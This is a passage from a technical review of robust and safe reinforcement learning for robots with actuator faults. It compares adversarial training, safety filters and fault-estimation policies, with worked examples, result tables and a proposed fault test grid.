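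The harder tests used a cart that must keep its pole within 0.2 radians of upright and a simulated quadrotor that must stay between heights of 0.5 and 1.5. In both, the disturbance acted through the same channels as the control, with up to half the control's strength. Over five training seeds, the finished policies never violated the constraints under the learned adversary, while SAC with an ordinary cost budget and a safe-set method that ignores disturbances both violated them substantially. However, the adversary came from the method's own training, so the policies were not tested against a newly trained one. The policies also violated the constraints often during training, which is why Li and colleagues restrict the learning to simulators.

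Their multiplier is a single number applied to the average safety value over many states, so a large margin in one state can hide a negative value in another. An expected-cost budget has the same flaw. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* replaces the number with a network that outputs a multiplier for each state. It also trains two adversaries, one against reward and one against safety. Outside the safe set, where a violation may be unavoidable, the task policy's only objective is to minimize it.

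The evaluation covered a cart and pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker, again with five seeds. The method stayed safe with no adversary and under each of its own two adversaries. A version without the reward adversary was equally safe but received considerably less reward. On the walker, the disturbances were forces on the torso and feet rather than changes to the joint torques, so this result provides little evidence about actuator faults.

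Rao and colleagues merge the two objectives in one critic with a method called JointSAC. It caps the estimated return at a scaled-up safety value, so an unsafe action gets a low estimate however much reward it earns. They tested it on 11 simulated tasks, with 1,500 episodes each. Its highest average cost was 0.03, on Hopper, where it earned a reward of 3,267. A filter that switches to a fallback policy earned 1,170 there with no cost.

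The proof behind JointSAC would not hold if actions could be overridden. JointSAC's safety critic averages over random next states, and the proof assumes that this average is negative for every action that could leave the safe set. Suppose the agent's action leads to a safety value of 1, but with probability 0.1 an override replaces it and leads to a value of −0.5. The average is 0.85, so the critic would rate the action as safe despite a 10% chance of leaving the set.

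### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the task policy unchanged and corrects its commands while the robot runs. The simplest kind lets every command through until the next state could have a negative safety value, then switches to a fallback. Control barrier functions intervene earlier, by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, prove that the exact safety value is itself a barrier function and protects the whole robust safe set. Their filter picks the command closest to the requested one that satisfies

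min over b of V_g(s′) ≥ β(V_g(s))

where β sets how much of the margin must survive each step.

With an NR adversary at α = 0.1, the vehicle at 3 m has a safety value of 0.5 m. If the task policy commands coasting and β requires 90 per cent of this margin to remain, the filter brakes at about 44 per cent of full command, because coasting would leave 0.41 m in the worst case, below the required 0.45 m. A switching filter would let the vehicle coast for five steps and then brake fully.

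That difference matters when the safety value is only approximate, because the switching filter has no margin for error. Oh and colleagues tested both filters on a simulated Go2. An adversary could push anywhere on the robot's torso, in any direction, with up to 50 newtons, and a trial failed if a corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. Over 50 trials per condition, the robot stayed safe in 100 per cent of trials with the barrier filter, 38 per cent with the switching filter and 16 per cent with no filter. With no failures in 50 trials, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the barrier filter's failure rate against this one learned adversary is below about 6 per cent.

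A barrier function designed for healthy actuators gives weaker protection when they are faulty. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) shows that if an error is added to the command, the barrier function generally keeps the system only within a larger set than the intended one. In the braking example, a controller that waits until it is 2.0 m from the wall to brake overshoots by 0.5 m under the NR adversary, so the designer would have to place the stopping line 0.5 m in front of the wall.

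For a lasting loss of brake torque, *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) proves safety when actuator parameters are unknown and commands are limited. Its filter uses estimated parameters to predict where a backup controller would take the system, and adds a margin for the estimation error.

Some faults have effects that depend on the command, which can change which actions are safe. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, use a simulated car whose steering command may flip its sign at any step. Turning right to avoid an obstacle is then unsafe because the car may turn left. Driving straight past it is safe because flipping the sign of a zero command changes nothing. They also built a filter for a real robot arm, using a dynamics model learned from camera images, which reduced the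 failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent.

### What a learned safety value certifies

If the exact safety value at a state is zero or more, the robot can stay safe forever from that state, provided that the dynamics model is correct and the disturbance stays within the modelled limits. The robot may still become unsafe if its policy ignores the value. A learned value doesn't guarantee safety by itself, because the network may be wrong at states where the safety margin is small.

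If the error were known to be at most e everywhere, the designer could require a learned value of at least e. Training doesn't provide such a bound. In theory, the designer could get one by checking how closely the network satisfies the discounted recursion. If the mismatch is at most r in every state, the error is at most r/(1 − γ). With r at 1 mm and γ at 0.9999, the bound is 10 m, which is useless for a vehicle that stops in 2.5 m. A smaller γ tightens the bound but brings back the problem of doomed states with positive values. Also, a tester can measure the mismatch only in states reached in testing.

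Oh and colleagues prove that if the learned adversary is the worst among those with similar network weights, passing their filter's check against it means passing against all of them. A very different adversary could still do more damage. They suggest two further checks: conformal prediction, which uses test runs to calibrate the safety threshold and gives a statistical guarantee for similar conditions, and simulating the next few seconds against the adversary before each command. Both depend on the simulated faults, so a perfectly accurate safety value for α = 0.1 still gives the vehicle at 3 m a margin of half a metre, even if its brakes have lost half their torque.

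## One robust policy or a policy that detects the fault

A vehicle with healthy brakes can stop from 4 m/s in 2 m, but it needs 4 m if it has lost half its brake torque. The designer can train one policy to tolerate every fault in the model, but that policy must start braking 4 m from the wall every time, even when the brakes are healthy. The designer can instead train a policy that uses recent commands and the resulting motion to infer the current fault, and brakes early only when that fault requires it.

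### Why a lasting fault leaves a trace

Suppose a motor with residual effectiveness h receives commands a₁, a₂ and so on, and a sensor measures each executed torque with a random error of standard deviation σ. The least-squares estimate of h after n steps has a standard error of

σ / √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

With σ at 0.1 of full torque and every command at 0.5, the error falls from 0.2 after one step to 0.06 after ten, because each step gives information about the same number.

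An action adversary gives the agent no such number to estimate. In a PR-MDP, an override at this step does not change the chance of one at the next. In an NR-MDP, the agent may be able to work out what the adversary has just done, but the guarantee has to hold whatever the adversary does next. The adversary could imitate a weak left knee until the robot shifts its weight to the right, then attack the right knee. Memory helps when the fault does not change, as in Grand-Clément's two-model example.

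The formula also implies that a fault stays hidden while the commands are close to zero. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with two control channels, where the second is either healthy or at half strength. If the controller never uses the second channel, both cases predict the same measurements, and no amount of data can tell them apart.

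Their method keeps a probability for each candidate fault and updates it by Bayes' rule. Starting from even odds for the motor above, it takes about one step at a command of 0.5 to distinguish h = 0.5 from h = 1 with 95 per cent confidence. At a command of 0.05 it takes about 94 steps, or nearly two seconds at 50 steps a second.

Kong and colleagues also simulated a satellite that could lose torque about any of its three axes. Under its normal attitude controller's commands, fault identification failed in more than 45 per cent of trials, even with a long window of data. Commands chosen to distinguish the candidate faults quickly reduced the failure rate.

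The weak brake is such a hidden fault because it does not change how the vehicle coasts. Tapping the brake at half command for a tenth of a second would slow a healthy vehicle by 0.2 m/s and the faulty one by 0.1 m/s. Without such a test, a policy that infers faults still has to allow for weak brakes.

### Estimating the health of each joint

Zhang and colleagues describe the robot's condition with a health vector that lists h for every joint. Their neural network, HealthNet, estimates this vector from the last ten observations and commands plus the current observation, giving each joint a value between 0 and 1. The policy receives the estimate and the current observation. The true vector is available in simulation, so training can reduce the estimate's squared error while the policy learns to act on the estimate.

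They compared the result with a nominal policy and with a policy trained on the same faults but without the estimate. The table gives average returns, and success rates for the arm, all with weakened joints.

| Task | Nominal | Trained on faults, no estimate | Trained on faults, with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.89 | 16.86 | 52.14 |
| Cassie, rough ground | 16.94 | 20.57 | 38.29 |
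| Go2, flat ground | 12.37 | 18.22 | 36.07 |
| Two-legged Walker, running | 237.24 | 266.70 | 370.14 |
| Robot arm, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Training with faults helped little by itself, and on the stacking task it did slightly worse than nominal training. But the policy without the estimate also lacked the ten-step history, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of an explicit health vector from that of memory. An ablation partly addresses this by replacing the vector with a single number for overall severity. That policy reached 82.3 per cent of full performance, so it helps to know which joint is weak. No variant gave the policy the raw history without an estimate.

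A comparison by Zhong and colleagues comes closer. Their leg policy receives 30 past observations, and a separate estimator adds a fault probability for each joint. Removing the estimator's output from the leg policy's input lowered average survival from 91.8 to 67.7 per cent at h = 0.1, and from 80.8 to 52.5 per cent with a dead joint. An explicit fault estimate can evidently help a policy that already receives past observations.

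The Cassie result is large, but it comes from three training seeds and only from simulation, where "dead" joints can still carry weight. Most test episodes began with the fault already present, so they did not test the moment of failure. The policy with the estimate also did no better than the nominal one in about 16 per cent of Cassie's fault conditions. Zhang and colleagues did not include a policy trained against an action adversary, so their results do not show whether estimating the fault works better than training for robustness.

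### A separate expert for each diagnosis

Turrisi and colleagues use the diagnosis to switch between several "expert" networks. A shared encoder processes all observations, and the selected expert then computes the action. The design assumes that a diagnosis is available. Theirs comes from a detection network trained on simulated fault labels to pick one of the four leg-failure cases.

They compared this mixture of experts with a single network on 8,192 simulated Go2 robots. The two did about equally well on healthy robots, but the experts earned more reward with one failed leg, and their lead was largest when both hind legs had failed. Experts with 32 units per layer roughly matched a single network with 128, which is useful on a robot with a small computer.

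On a real Go2, they switched off both hind legs and drove the robot across flat ground on its forelegs. They then switched all the legs back on, disabled only the left hind leg, and drove the robot over rocks on the other three. They report no trial counts, and no figures for how quickly or accurately the detector works. Accuracy matters because a wrong diagnosis puts the wrong expert in control. If the detector decided that a healthy robot's hind legs had both failed, the robot might drop to the ground and start dragging itself.

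Each expert also needs its own training data. Turrisi and colleagues ran more than 16,384 simulations in parallel, about 4,096 per case. At that rate, training one expert for the healthy robot and one for each of twelve joints would take about 53,000 parallel simulations. Adding an expert for every pair of joints would raise the total to about 324,000.

### Inferring the fault without naming it

The policy that Gravina and colleagues trained for the 68 kg Kyon uses an encoder to compress its last three observations into 32 numbers, and it never outputs a diagnosis. The critic, which is used only during training, has its own encoder that also receives the true status of each joint. An extra loss term pulls the policy's 32 numbers towards the critic's.

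Three observations span only 0.04 seconds. Going from one observation to two gave the largest improvement, and extending the history to seven added little. Each observation includes the previous command and the joint angles, so two in a row are enough to show how a joint responded. These results average five training runs per variant. A policy with direct access to the fault status still did best.

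The policy also sets its own stepping frequency, nominally 1.25 steps per second for each leg, because a heavy robot has too little spare torque to recover its balance with quick steps. After a front knee failed in simulation, Kyon stepped faster while standing on one leg and slower on two. A policy that could not adjust its stepping frequency also found a three-legged gait, but the robot moved more jerkily.

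Gravina and colleagues tested each trained policy on 1,024 simulated robots, with a random joint losing power five seconds into the run. In a second simulator, Kyon climbed 10 cm steps and 13° ramps with a failed joint. In the much narrower hardware test, the robot kept walking on flat ground after its rear-left knee lost power, with the terrain input set to zero.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults*, keep the healthy policy frozen and train a second network to add bounded corrections. The robot is a 16-joint hand that rotates a cube. A trial succeeds if the cube does not fall and keeps turning at at least 5 degrees a second for ten seconds after the fault.

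| Policy | Success, healthy | Success, with faults | Cube dropped, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy policy alone | 97.5% | 87.7% | 1.6% |
| Retrained on faults | 99.2% | 88.0% | 1.8% |
| Healthy policy plus corrections | 99.1% | 91.3% | 0.8% |

Training on faults did not reduce performance on the healthy hand, although both fault-trained policies also had more training in total. Each row comes from one training run, so a different seed could change a three-point lead. On the real hand, with faults injected by software, all three policies kept between 83 and 87 per cent of their own earlier rotation speed, so the hardware results show little difference in fault tolerance.

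### The price of constant caution

Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*. They reduced the actuators of a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot, to 0.76 of normal strength after 500 of 5,000 steps. Their baselines include RARL, an older adversarial training method, and three methods that infer hidden conditions from recent experience. The second column gives each policy's final reward as a fraction of its reward before the fault.

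| Method | Fraction of own reward kept | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal training | 0.43 | 9,562 |
| Domain randomization | 0.38 | 9,578 |
| Adversarial training (RARL) | 1.08 | 10,425 |
| Inference (OSI) | 0.55 | 13,458 |
| Inference (RMA) | 0.64 | 15,208 |
| Inference (PEARL) | 0.91 | 18,260 |

The adversarially trained policy lost no reward to the fault, but all three inferring policies earned more in total. The published figures imply that the adversarially trained policy's normal reward was about 2.0 per step, compared with about 4.0 for PEARL. Its reward held steady under the fault because adversarial training had already lowered it by about half. The inferring methods also differed widely in performance, so adding inference does not ensure a good recovery.

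This result covers only one robot and one actuator loss, and RARL is neither a PR-MDP nor an NR-MDP method. The rule for partial loss implies that an NR adversary with α = 0.12 would cover h = 0.76. A policy trained at that strength might give up much less performance, but none of these studies tested one.

Jayasinghe and colleagues' own method adds limited corrections to a frozen policy while the robot runs. With the corrections, the policy kept 0.67 of its normal reward in this test, compared with 0.43 without them. Under more severe losses both versions failed at the same point, so the corrections sped up recovery without widening the range of survivable faults. On a real robot arm with weakened actuators, average recovery time fell from 498 to 401 steps. With ten trials each and standard deviations around 200, the difference is about one standard error.

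### Delays, false alarms and unlisted faults

After a fault, the robot acts on the wrong diagnosis until the estimate changes. Zhong and colleagues' estimator found the faulty joint in about 0.05 seconds. Even in free fall, a robot would drop only 1.2 cm in that time, but it would drop 20 cm in 0.2 seconds. A longer window of data reduces mistakes but adds delay. In Kong and colleagues' work, the delay grew in proportion to the length of the window.

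False alarms deserve more attention than they get. At 50 steps a second, a detector that is wrong on 0.1 per cent of steps gives 180 wrong readings an hour. If a motor fails once in 1,000 hours, nearly all alarms are false. Zhang and colleagues, Turrisi and colleagues, and Zhong and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for a healthy robot in their main results.

An estimator can also misidentify faults missing from its training set. In a water-tank simulation by Kong and colleagues, 20 per cent of trials had a fault outside the candidate list. Plain Bayesian updating failed in 20 per cent of trials, because it matched every unlisted fault to a listed one. The failure rate approached zero once the researchers added a test that rejects candidates inconsistent with the data, and reset the probabilities whenever the test rejected all of them. HealthNet has no output for an unlisted fault, so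 it would have to represent a jammed knee as some value of h.

A policy that mislabels a fault can still work. Zhong and colleagues trained a policy only on weakened motors, then locked a joint on the real robot while it placed objects on a 90 cm table. The robot stayed upright in 14 of 20 trials and finished the task in 9. With a completely weakened joint instead, it stayed upright in 16 and finished in 13. These rates are imprecise because 20 trials is a small sample. Staying upright in 14 of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent.

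A robust policy avoids these problems because it does not need to identify the fault. Its guarantee holds from the first step, even for faults nobody listed, as long as they stay within the adversary's strength. However, it gives up some reward whenever the actuators are working normally.

For a limit the robot must never break, I would not rely on detection alone, because a brake that fails after the last test tap will still be undetected when the robot reaches the wall. I would keep enough margin to survive the worst listed fault until the estimator can respond, then use the estimate to recover performance. *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) takes a similar approach for a small simulated system. Its controller respects limits on states and commands for a whole set of possible models, and narrows the set as data arrive. Data that fit no model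 in the original set indicate a more severe, unlisted fault.

### What the studies leave out about constraints

None of the robot-learning studies in this comparison set a cost budget or reported how often a policy exceeded a torque or temperature limit. The closest measurements to constraint violations are falls, survival times and dropped cubes.

A robot that survives an actuator fault can still damage its remaining motors. When Kyon shifts from standing on four legs to three, the average load per leg rises from 167 to 222 newtons. If joint torque rises in proportion, the windings produce about 78 per cent more heat, because heat grows with the square of the current. Gravina and colleagues penalise torque in the reward, but unless torque is also limited, the policy can overheat a motor whenever the reward for walking outweighs the penalty.

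### A fault test grid

Deng and colleagues offer a good model for testing. They crossed six kinds of fault with 16 joints and three severities, and ran 48 episodes for each combination, 13,824 in total. This detail was useful because the effects varied widely. A bias in an index-finger joint cut the healthy policy's success by 52 points, while many other combinations did little harm.

For a walking robot with twelve motors, a reasonable starting grid is:

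| Dimension | Values | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Each of the twelve alone | An average over joints hides the weakest one |
| Severity | h = 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 | Mild losses are harder to detect, severe ones harder to survive |
| Onset | Before the first step, and at eight evenly spaced moments in a stride | A knee that fails under load is more dangerous than one that fails in the air |

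This makes 432 combinations. Running 300 episodes of each is enough to bound its failure rate at about 1 per cent if none fails, and takes 129,600 episodes in total. With 4,096 simulations running in parallel at real-time speed, 20-second episodes would take about 11 minutes. Testing all pairs of joints would add 9,504 combinations and about four hours.

Testing left and right joints separately is worth the small extra effort, because a trained policy may not be symmetric. *Beyond Topology* (2025) tested all twelve single-joint failures on a simulated Go2. Severely weakening every joint at once is less useful, because in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026), comparable faults on all of a humanoid's actuators made both frozen and adaptive policies collapse almost immediately.

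Some tests belong outside the grid:

- Several hours of healthy operation, to count false alarms and measure the cost of caution.
- Locked joints, biases and delays that the policy never met in training. Ayabe and colleagues say their own method would need reformulating for delays and saturation.
- A fault that clears, or moves to another joint, after the policy has adapted.

For each combination, the tester should record falls, reward, cost, the share of runs that exceed any per-step limit, and the time the estimator takes to identify the faulty joint. The worst of the 432 results will be partly due to bad luck, so the tester should rerun the worst combinations with new random seeds before reporting a figure.

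The same grid should also run on a nominal policy, a fault-trained policy with memory but no fault estimate, and a policy trained against an action adversary. Testing a policy that receives the true fault is also useful. If the robot still falls with that policy, a better estimator is unlikely to help, and the robot needs a different policy or a stronger motor.

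## Which parameter changes an action adversary can represent

The faults in the test grid all change what a motor delivers, but a robot's parameters can also shift while its motors stay healthy, as when it picks up a payload, steps onto a wet floor or gets a longer forearm. An action-robust policy's guarantee covers the models in its uncertainty set, so it extends to a heavier robot only if that robot is one of them. Otherwise the policy may still work, but the guarantee gives no reason to expect it to.

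### Rewriting a parameter error as a force

The best argument that action robustness does cover changed parameters comes from the equations of motion. Tessler and colleagues only remark that a heavier robot resembles one with an adversary pushing against it. Cha and colleagues give a full derivation. In a simulator, a robot with joint positions q obeys

M q̈ + C + G + F = τ

where M is the mass matrix, q̈ the acceleration and τ the motor torque. C stands for the forces that arise from motion, G for gravity and F for contact with the ground. On the real robot every term may differ, so M becomes M + ΔM, and so on. Moving all the differences to the right gives

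M q̈ + C + G + F = τ + (Δτ − ΔM q̈ − ΔC − ΔG − ΔF)

The left side is the original simulator again, and the bracket is a force added to the motor torque. The result is exact, however large the errors are and however many parameters are wrong at once. (The published formula also subtracts the actuator error Δτ, which should be added.)

The bracketed term includes the acceleration, so the force needed to reproduce a mass error depends on the torque the policy has just commanded. Cha and colleagues' perturbation network receives the previous command but not the current one, so it can only approximate a mass error.

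Using forces instead of parameters is an older idea. *Crossing The Gap* (2020) describes random force injection, which adds random forces to the simulator's degrees of freedom at every step. This leaves only 7 to 13 force ranges to tune. But these forces have a mean of zero, so they largely average out over a second, whereas extra mass resists every acceleration.

### A heavier and a lighter point mass

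A cart on a level, frictionless track accelerates at 4 m/s² under full force, or at 3.2 m/s² with 25 per cent more mass. In the derivation, ΔM is 0.25M and the acceleration is a/(1.25M), so the added force is −0.2a. The heavier cart therefore moves exactly like the original cart receiving 0.8 of the commanded force.

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, likewise treat changed mass and weak actuators together, as an unknown gain on the input. For the cart, 25 per cent more mass has the same effect as a motor with h = 0.8. By the rule for partial loss, an NR adversary with α = 0.1 can reproduce this effect. The same holds for a drone rising vertically, because acceleration due to gravity doesn't depend on mass, so the extra mass only scales the effect of its thrust by 0.8.

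A cart that is 20 per cent lighter behaves as if it received 1.25 times the command. To reproduce that, the adversary needs

0.9a + 0.1b = 1.25a

so b = 3.5a. Since b can't exceed 1, this works only for commands up to about 0.29 of the limit. At full command the light cart accelerates at 5 m/s², and no blend of two allowed actions gives more than 4.

| α | Heaviest cart covered at every command | Commands at which a 20% lighter cart is covered |
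|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.11 × normal mass | Up to 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 × | Up to 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 × | Up to 0.44 |
| 0.5 | Any mass | Up to 0.67 |

Even at α = 1, the adversary can match the lighter cart only up to a command of 0.8. A controller tuned for the normal cart will push the lighter one too hard and may overshoot.

The designer can avoid the problem by simulating the lightest cart expected, so that every other cart is heavier. If the mass may lie anywhere between 0.8 and 1.25 times normal, the heaviest cart is 1.56 times the simulated one, which requires α = 0.18. This makes the policy more cautious. A bounded additive error also works if the simulator doesn't clip the sum. In that case, ε = 0.25 covers the lighter cart and ε = 0.2 covers the heavier one. The scaling that Ayabe and colleagues use fits most closely because it multiplies the torque by a factor that stays fixed for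 the whole episode, and a factor of 1.25 would represent the lighter cart exactly.

Like the rule for partial loss, these NR figures assume that the adversary knows the command. Otherwise the heavier cart needs α = 0.2.

### Matched and unmatched disturbances

The cart has one direction of motion and one motor. Most robots that walk, drive or fly have more ways to move than motors, and then the direction of the added force matters as well as its size. Sinha, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation*, define the distinction for systems of the form

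next state = Ax + Bu + f(x) + noise

where x is the state, u the command and f the unknown part of the dynamics. The error f is matched if, in every state, some command would have the same effect, so that f(x) = Bu for some u. Otherwise it is unmatched. This definition ignores limits on u, so a matched error can still be too large for a given α.

An arm bolted to a bench has a motor for every joint, so any added force on its joints is matched. The designer only has to check the size of that force, but must consider all joints together. Suppose a heavier forearm makes the elbow respond as if it had received 0.8 of its own command plus 0.1 of the shoulder's. The rule for partial loss gives α = 0.1 for the reduction in the elbow's own command alone. Including the shoulder's contribution raises the required α to 0.15.

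Now consider a robot in mid-air that swings a leg. The hip motor turns the leg one way and the torso the other. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both turn about the same fixed axis, with a moment of inertia of 1 kg·m² for the leg and 4 kg·m² for the torso. A torque of 4 N·m then has these effects:

| | Leg acceleration | Torso acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Normal torso | 4 rad/s² | −1 rad/s² |
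| Torso with 25% more inertia | 4 rad/s² | −0.8 rad/s² |
| Normal torso, torque cut to 3.2 N·m | 3.2 rad/s² | −0.8 rad/s² |

The adversary can reproduce the parameter change's effect on either the torso or the leg, but not both, because the missing force acts only on the torso and a hip motor can't turn the torso without also turning the leg.

Cheng and colleagues split such an error into a matched part and an unmatched part at right angles to it. Here the best correction reduces the torque by only 0.047 N·m and removes about 3 per cent of the error in the two accelerations. The rest is unmatched. Their controller estimates both parts but cancels only the matched one, because no command can directly cancel the unmatched part.

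### A body without a motor

*Physical AI* (2026) points out that six of a legged robot's degrees of freedom, three for the body's position and three for its orientation, have no actuator. The equations of motion for these six contain no joint torque. The joints move the body only indirectly, by swinging a limb or pushing against the ground.

The A1, a four-legged robot in *Predictive Control with Indirect Adaptive Laws for Payload Transportation by Quadrupedal Robots* (2026), has 18 degrees of freedom and 12 motors. It weighs 12.45 kg and carried payloads of up to 13.6 kg. The largest payload adds about 133 newtons of weight to the robot's body, which no motor pushes on directly.

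Cha and colleagues can still write such an error as a "joint torque" because they include virtual joints, which describe the motion of the body and have no motors. In training, they therefore push on the body with up to 80 N and disturb the real joints by up to 50 N·m. Their derivation supports robustness to forces on every degree of freedom, a stronger requirement than robustness to disturbed actions, because an action adversary can act only on the real joints.

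Even their perturbations don't cover every parameter error. They assume turning moments on the body are negligible and leave them out. A 3 kg battery mounted 20 cm in front of the body's centre would add a moment of about 6 N·m. Their cap on the body force is also too low to represent some mass errors. Their humanoid weighs about 100 kg, and their comparison policy trained with link masses up to 40 per cent above normal. If every link were that heavy, the extra weight would be about 390 newtons, nearly five times the cap.

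*Residual Physics Learning and System Identification for Sim-to-real Transfer of Policies* (2023) uses the same solution for a legged robot that hangs from a balloon. The paper corrects the simulator with forces of up to 1 newton in each direction on the balloon's centre of mass, where the robot has no motor.

Contact with the ground makes part of an error in torso mass matched. Suppose a simulator models a 10 kg body standing on a light leg that pushes straight down, but the real body weighs 12.5 kg. A push of 125 newtons accelerates the real body upwards at 0.2 m/s². An adversary that cuts the push to 100 newtons in the simulator gives the 10 kg body the same acceleration. But the real foot presses on the floor with 125 newtons and the simulated one with 100, so the real robot could violate a limit on foot force that the simulated robot satisfies. Once the foot leaves the floor, the leg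 can no longer reproduce the extra mass's effect on how the body responds to a gust of wind.

### Friction and link length

Friction in a joint acts along the motor's axis, so it is matched. Suppose a joint has 3 N·m more friction than in its simulator, and its motor is rated at 30 N·m. An NR adversary with α = 0.1 can reproduce this friction while the motor drives the joint forwards. When the motor brakes at full torque, friction helps it, and the joint receives 1.1 times the rated torque. This is outside the range of any blend, and a constant bias can exceed that range in the same way. An additive error of ε = 0.1 covers both driving and braking if the simulator doesn't clip the sum of action and error.

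Ground friction is different because it limits the force between foot and floor. Suppose a foot carries 100 newtons and the policy pushes sideways with 50. On a simulated floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the foot holds and the body receives all 50 newtons. On a real floor with a coefficient of 0.3, the foot slides and the body receives only 30. An adversary could make the simulated foot slide only by raising the push above 80 newtons, and the body would then receive 80 newtons instead of 30.

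Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Contact-UAN*. They train a network on recordings of a real humanoid to correct the commands in a simulator, so that the simulated joints move like the real ones. The corrections represent motor errors. The simulator's mass, contact and collision physics stay unchanged, and training still varies ground friction separately. In a simulated test with only joint errors, such as damping, friction and delay, the corrections reduced the joint-position error from 0.072 to 0.018 rad.

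Changing a link's length can change the task as well as the dynamics. If a 30 cm forearm becomes 10 per cent longer, some choice of torques can still give a bolted-down arm the same joint motion. But the hand is 3 cm further out at the same joint angles, so a reward for touching a target changes even if the joint motion doesn't. A longer shin also meets the floor at joint angles where the simulated foot is still in the air, and no motor torque can create the missing ground force in the simulation.

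Which errors an action adversary can represent also depends on the kind of command it changes. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, simulate a Go2 whose policy sends target angles 50 times a second, while the feedback rule updates the torques 1,000 times a second. A correction to the target angle therefore stays fixed for 20 torque updates. The force from a mass error can change during that time, so even a matched error may not have an exact equivalent in the policy's actions. Torque corrections can follow those changes, and corrections to external forces or directly to the next state can represent still more errors.

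### Why the PR-MDP excludes lasting shifts

Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020), in *An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch*, give a formula for all the dynamics that one can produce by changing commands:

P_g(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, ã) g(ã | s, a)

Here g is any rule that replaces the command a with another action ã, possibly at random. Every action adversary is a restricted rule of this kind. An NR adversary can only choose an ã within α of (1 − α)a. A PR adversary must leave the command unchanged with probability 1 − α.

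The PR restriction rules out the heavy cart. At 50 steps a second, a full command raises the normal cart's speed by 0.08 m/s per step. In every PR model with α = 0.1, the gain is still 0.08 m/s with probability at least 0.9, but the heavy cart gains 0.064 m/s every time. If the dynamics are deterministic, even a tiny shift therefore lies outside the set for any α below 1 if it changes the next state at every step. The heavy cart stays outside the set when normally distributed noise is added to the speed, because at high enough speeds its probabilities fall below 0.9 times the normal cart's, which the PR-MDP doesn't allow.

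PR training may still help with extra mass, because the PR cart's average acceleration can match the heavy cart's. If every override commands full reverse, the PR cart gains 0.064 m/s per step on average. After one second at full command, its mean speed is 3.2 m/s, the same as the heavy cart's, with a standard deviation of 0.34 m/s. At 500 steps a second, the standard deviation falls to 0.11 m/s. The two carts then behave much alike in a task that depends mainly on speed over a second or so. This similarity is a reason to test a PR policy on heavier robots, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will work on them.

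### When the guarantee carries over

For an NR-MDP and a policy with one fixed action per state, action robustness does imply robustness to a parameter shift under three conditions:

1. The shift is matched. In every state the policy can reach, some action gives the normal robot the same next state as the command gives the changed robot.
2. That action is within the adversary's reach, between (1 − α)a − α and (1 − α)a + α for each motor.
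3. The changed robot receives the same reward at each step as the normal robot does under that adversary. For a guarantee on cost, the costs must agree too.

The changed robot is then equivalent to the normal robot facing one particular adversary. The guarantee is a minimum over all adversaries, so the policy earns at least that much on the changed robot. Desai and colleagues prove the related result that two systems with the same transitions and rewards have the same optimal policies. They assume for simplicity that some change of actions can reproduce the target system exactly.

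The guarantee holds against an adversary that may change its behaviour at every step, so it also covers a mass that never changes, just as it covers a permanently weak motor. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), methods that vary physical parameters usually hold them fixed within an episode. A policy that copes with every fixed mass may still fail against a force that changes direction.

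If a small unmatched part remains, a weaker guarantee may survive. Let u be the largest distance between the changed robot's next state and the nearest one the adversary can produce. Suppose also that the policy's value against this nearest adversary changes by at most L per unit of distance in the state. The changed robot then earns at least

guarantee − γLu / (1 − γ)

provided that the rewards still agree. In the leg-swing example, the unmatched part changes the speeds by about 0.004 rad/s per step. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the loss is at most 0.4. The difficulty is L. Near the point where a robot falls over, a tiny change of state can decide whether it keeps earning reward, so L may be too large for the bound to be useful.

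### What happens to the cost

As with overrides, a guarantee on worst-case reward does not bound cost. A policy may compensate for 25 per cent more mass by pushing 25 per cent harder, which keeps the reward the same but produces about 56 per cent more heat in the motor windings.

A guarantee on worst-case cost can also fail if the cost depends on the executed action. The adversary imitates extra mass by reducing the torque, but on a heavier robot the motor still delivers the full command. This can break a budget, as in the heavy cart example. Suppose each step above 0.4 of full force costs 1, without discounting. The policy commands 0.45 until the cart reaches 1.44 m/s, and then the run ends.

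| Cart | Highest cost |
|---|---|
| NR adversary with α = 0.1, cost on executed force | 45 |
| Real cart with 25% more mass | 50 |
| NR adversary with α = 0.1, cost on commanded force | 60 |

In the first row, the adversary can slow the cart by reducing the force below 0.4, but those steps incur no cost. If it keeps the force just above 0.4, every step incurs a cost of 1, but the cart reaches its final speed after 45 steps. The heavy cart is slow and still incurs cost. With a budget of 47, the policy would be robustly feasible in the NR-MDP but over budget on the heavy cart.

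Charging the cost to the commanded force, as in the last row, closes this gap, just as it does when a gearbox loses torque.

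## What tests with changed mass and friction show

A legged robot on a slippery floor does not meet the conditions for an action-robust guarantee to carry over. Its policy may still work, which researchers can test by changing the mass or friction and running the policy. The best-known tests of this kind date from 2017 to 2023, and better learning algorithms have since replaced most of those they used. The scores are therefore out of date, but the comparisons between adversaries are still useful because, within each study, the policies ran on the same simulated robots.

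### External forces

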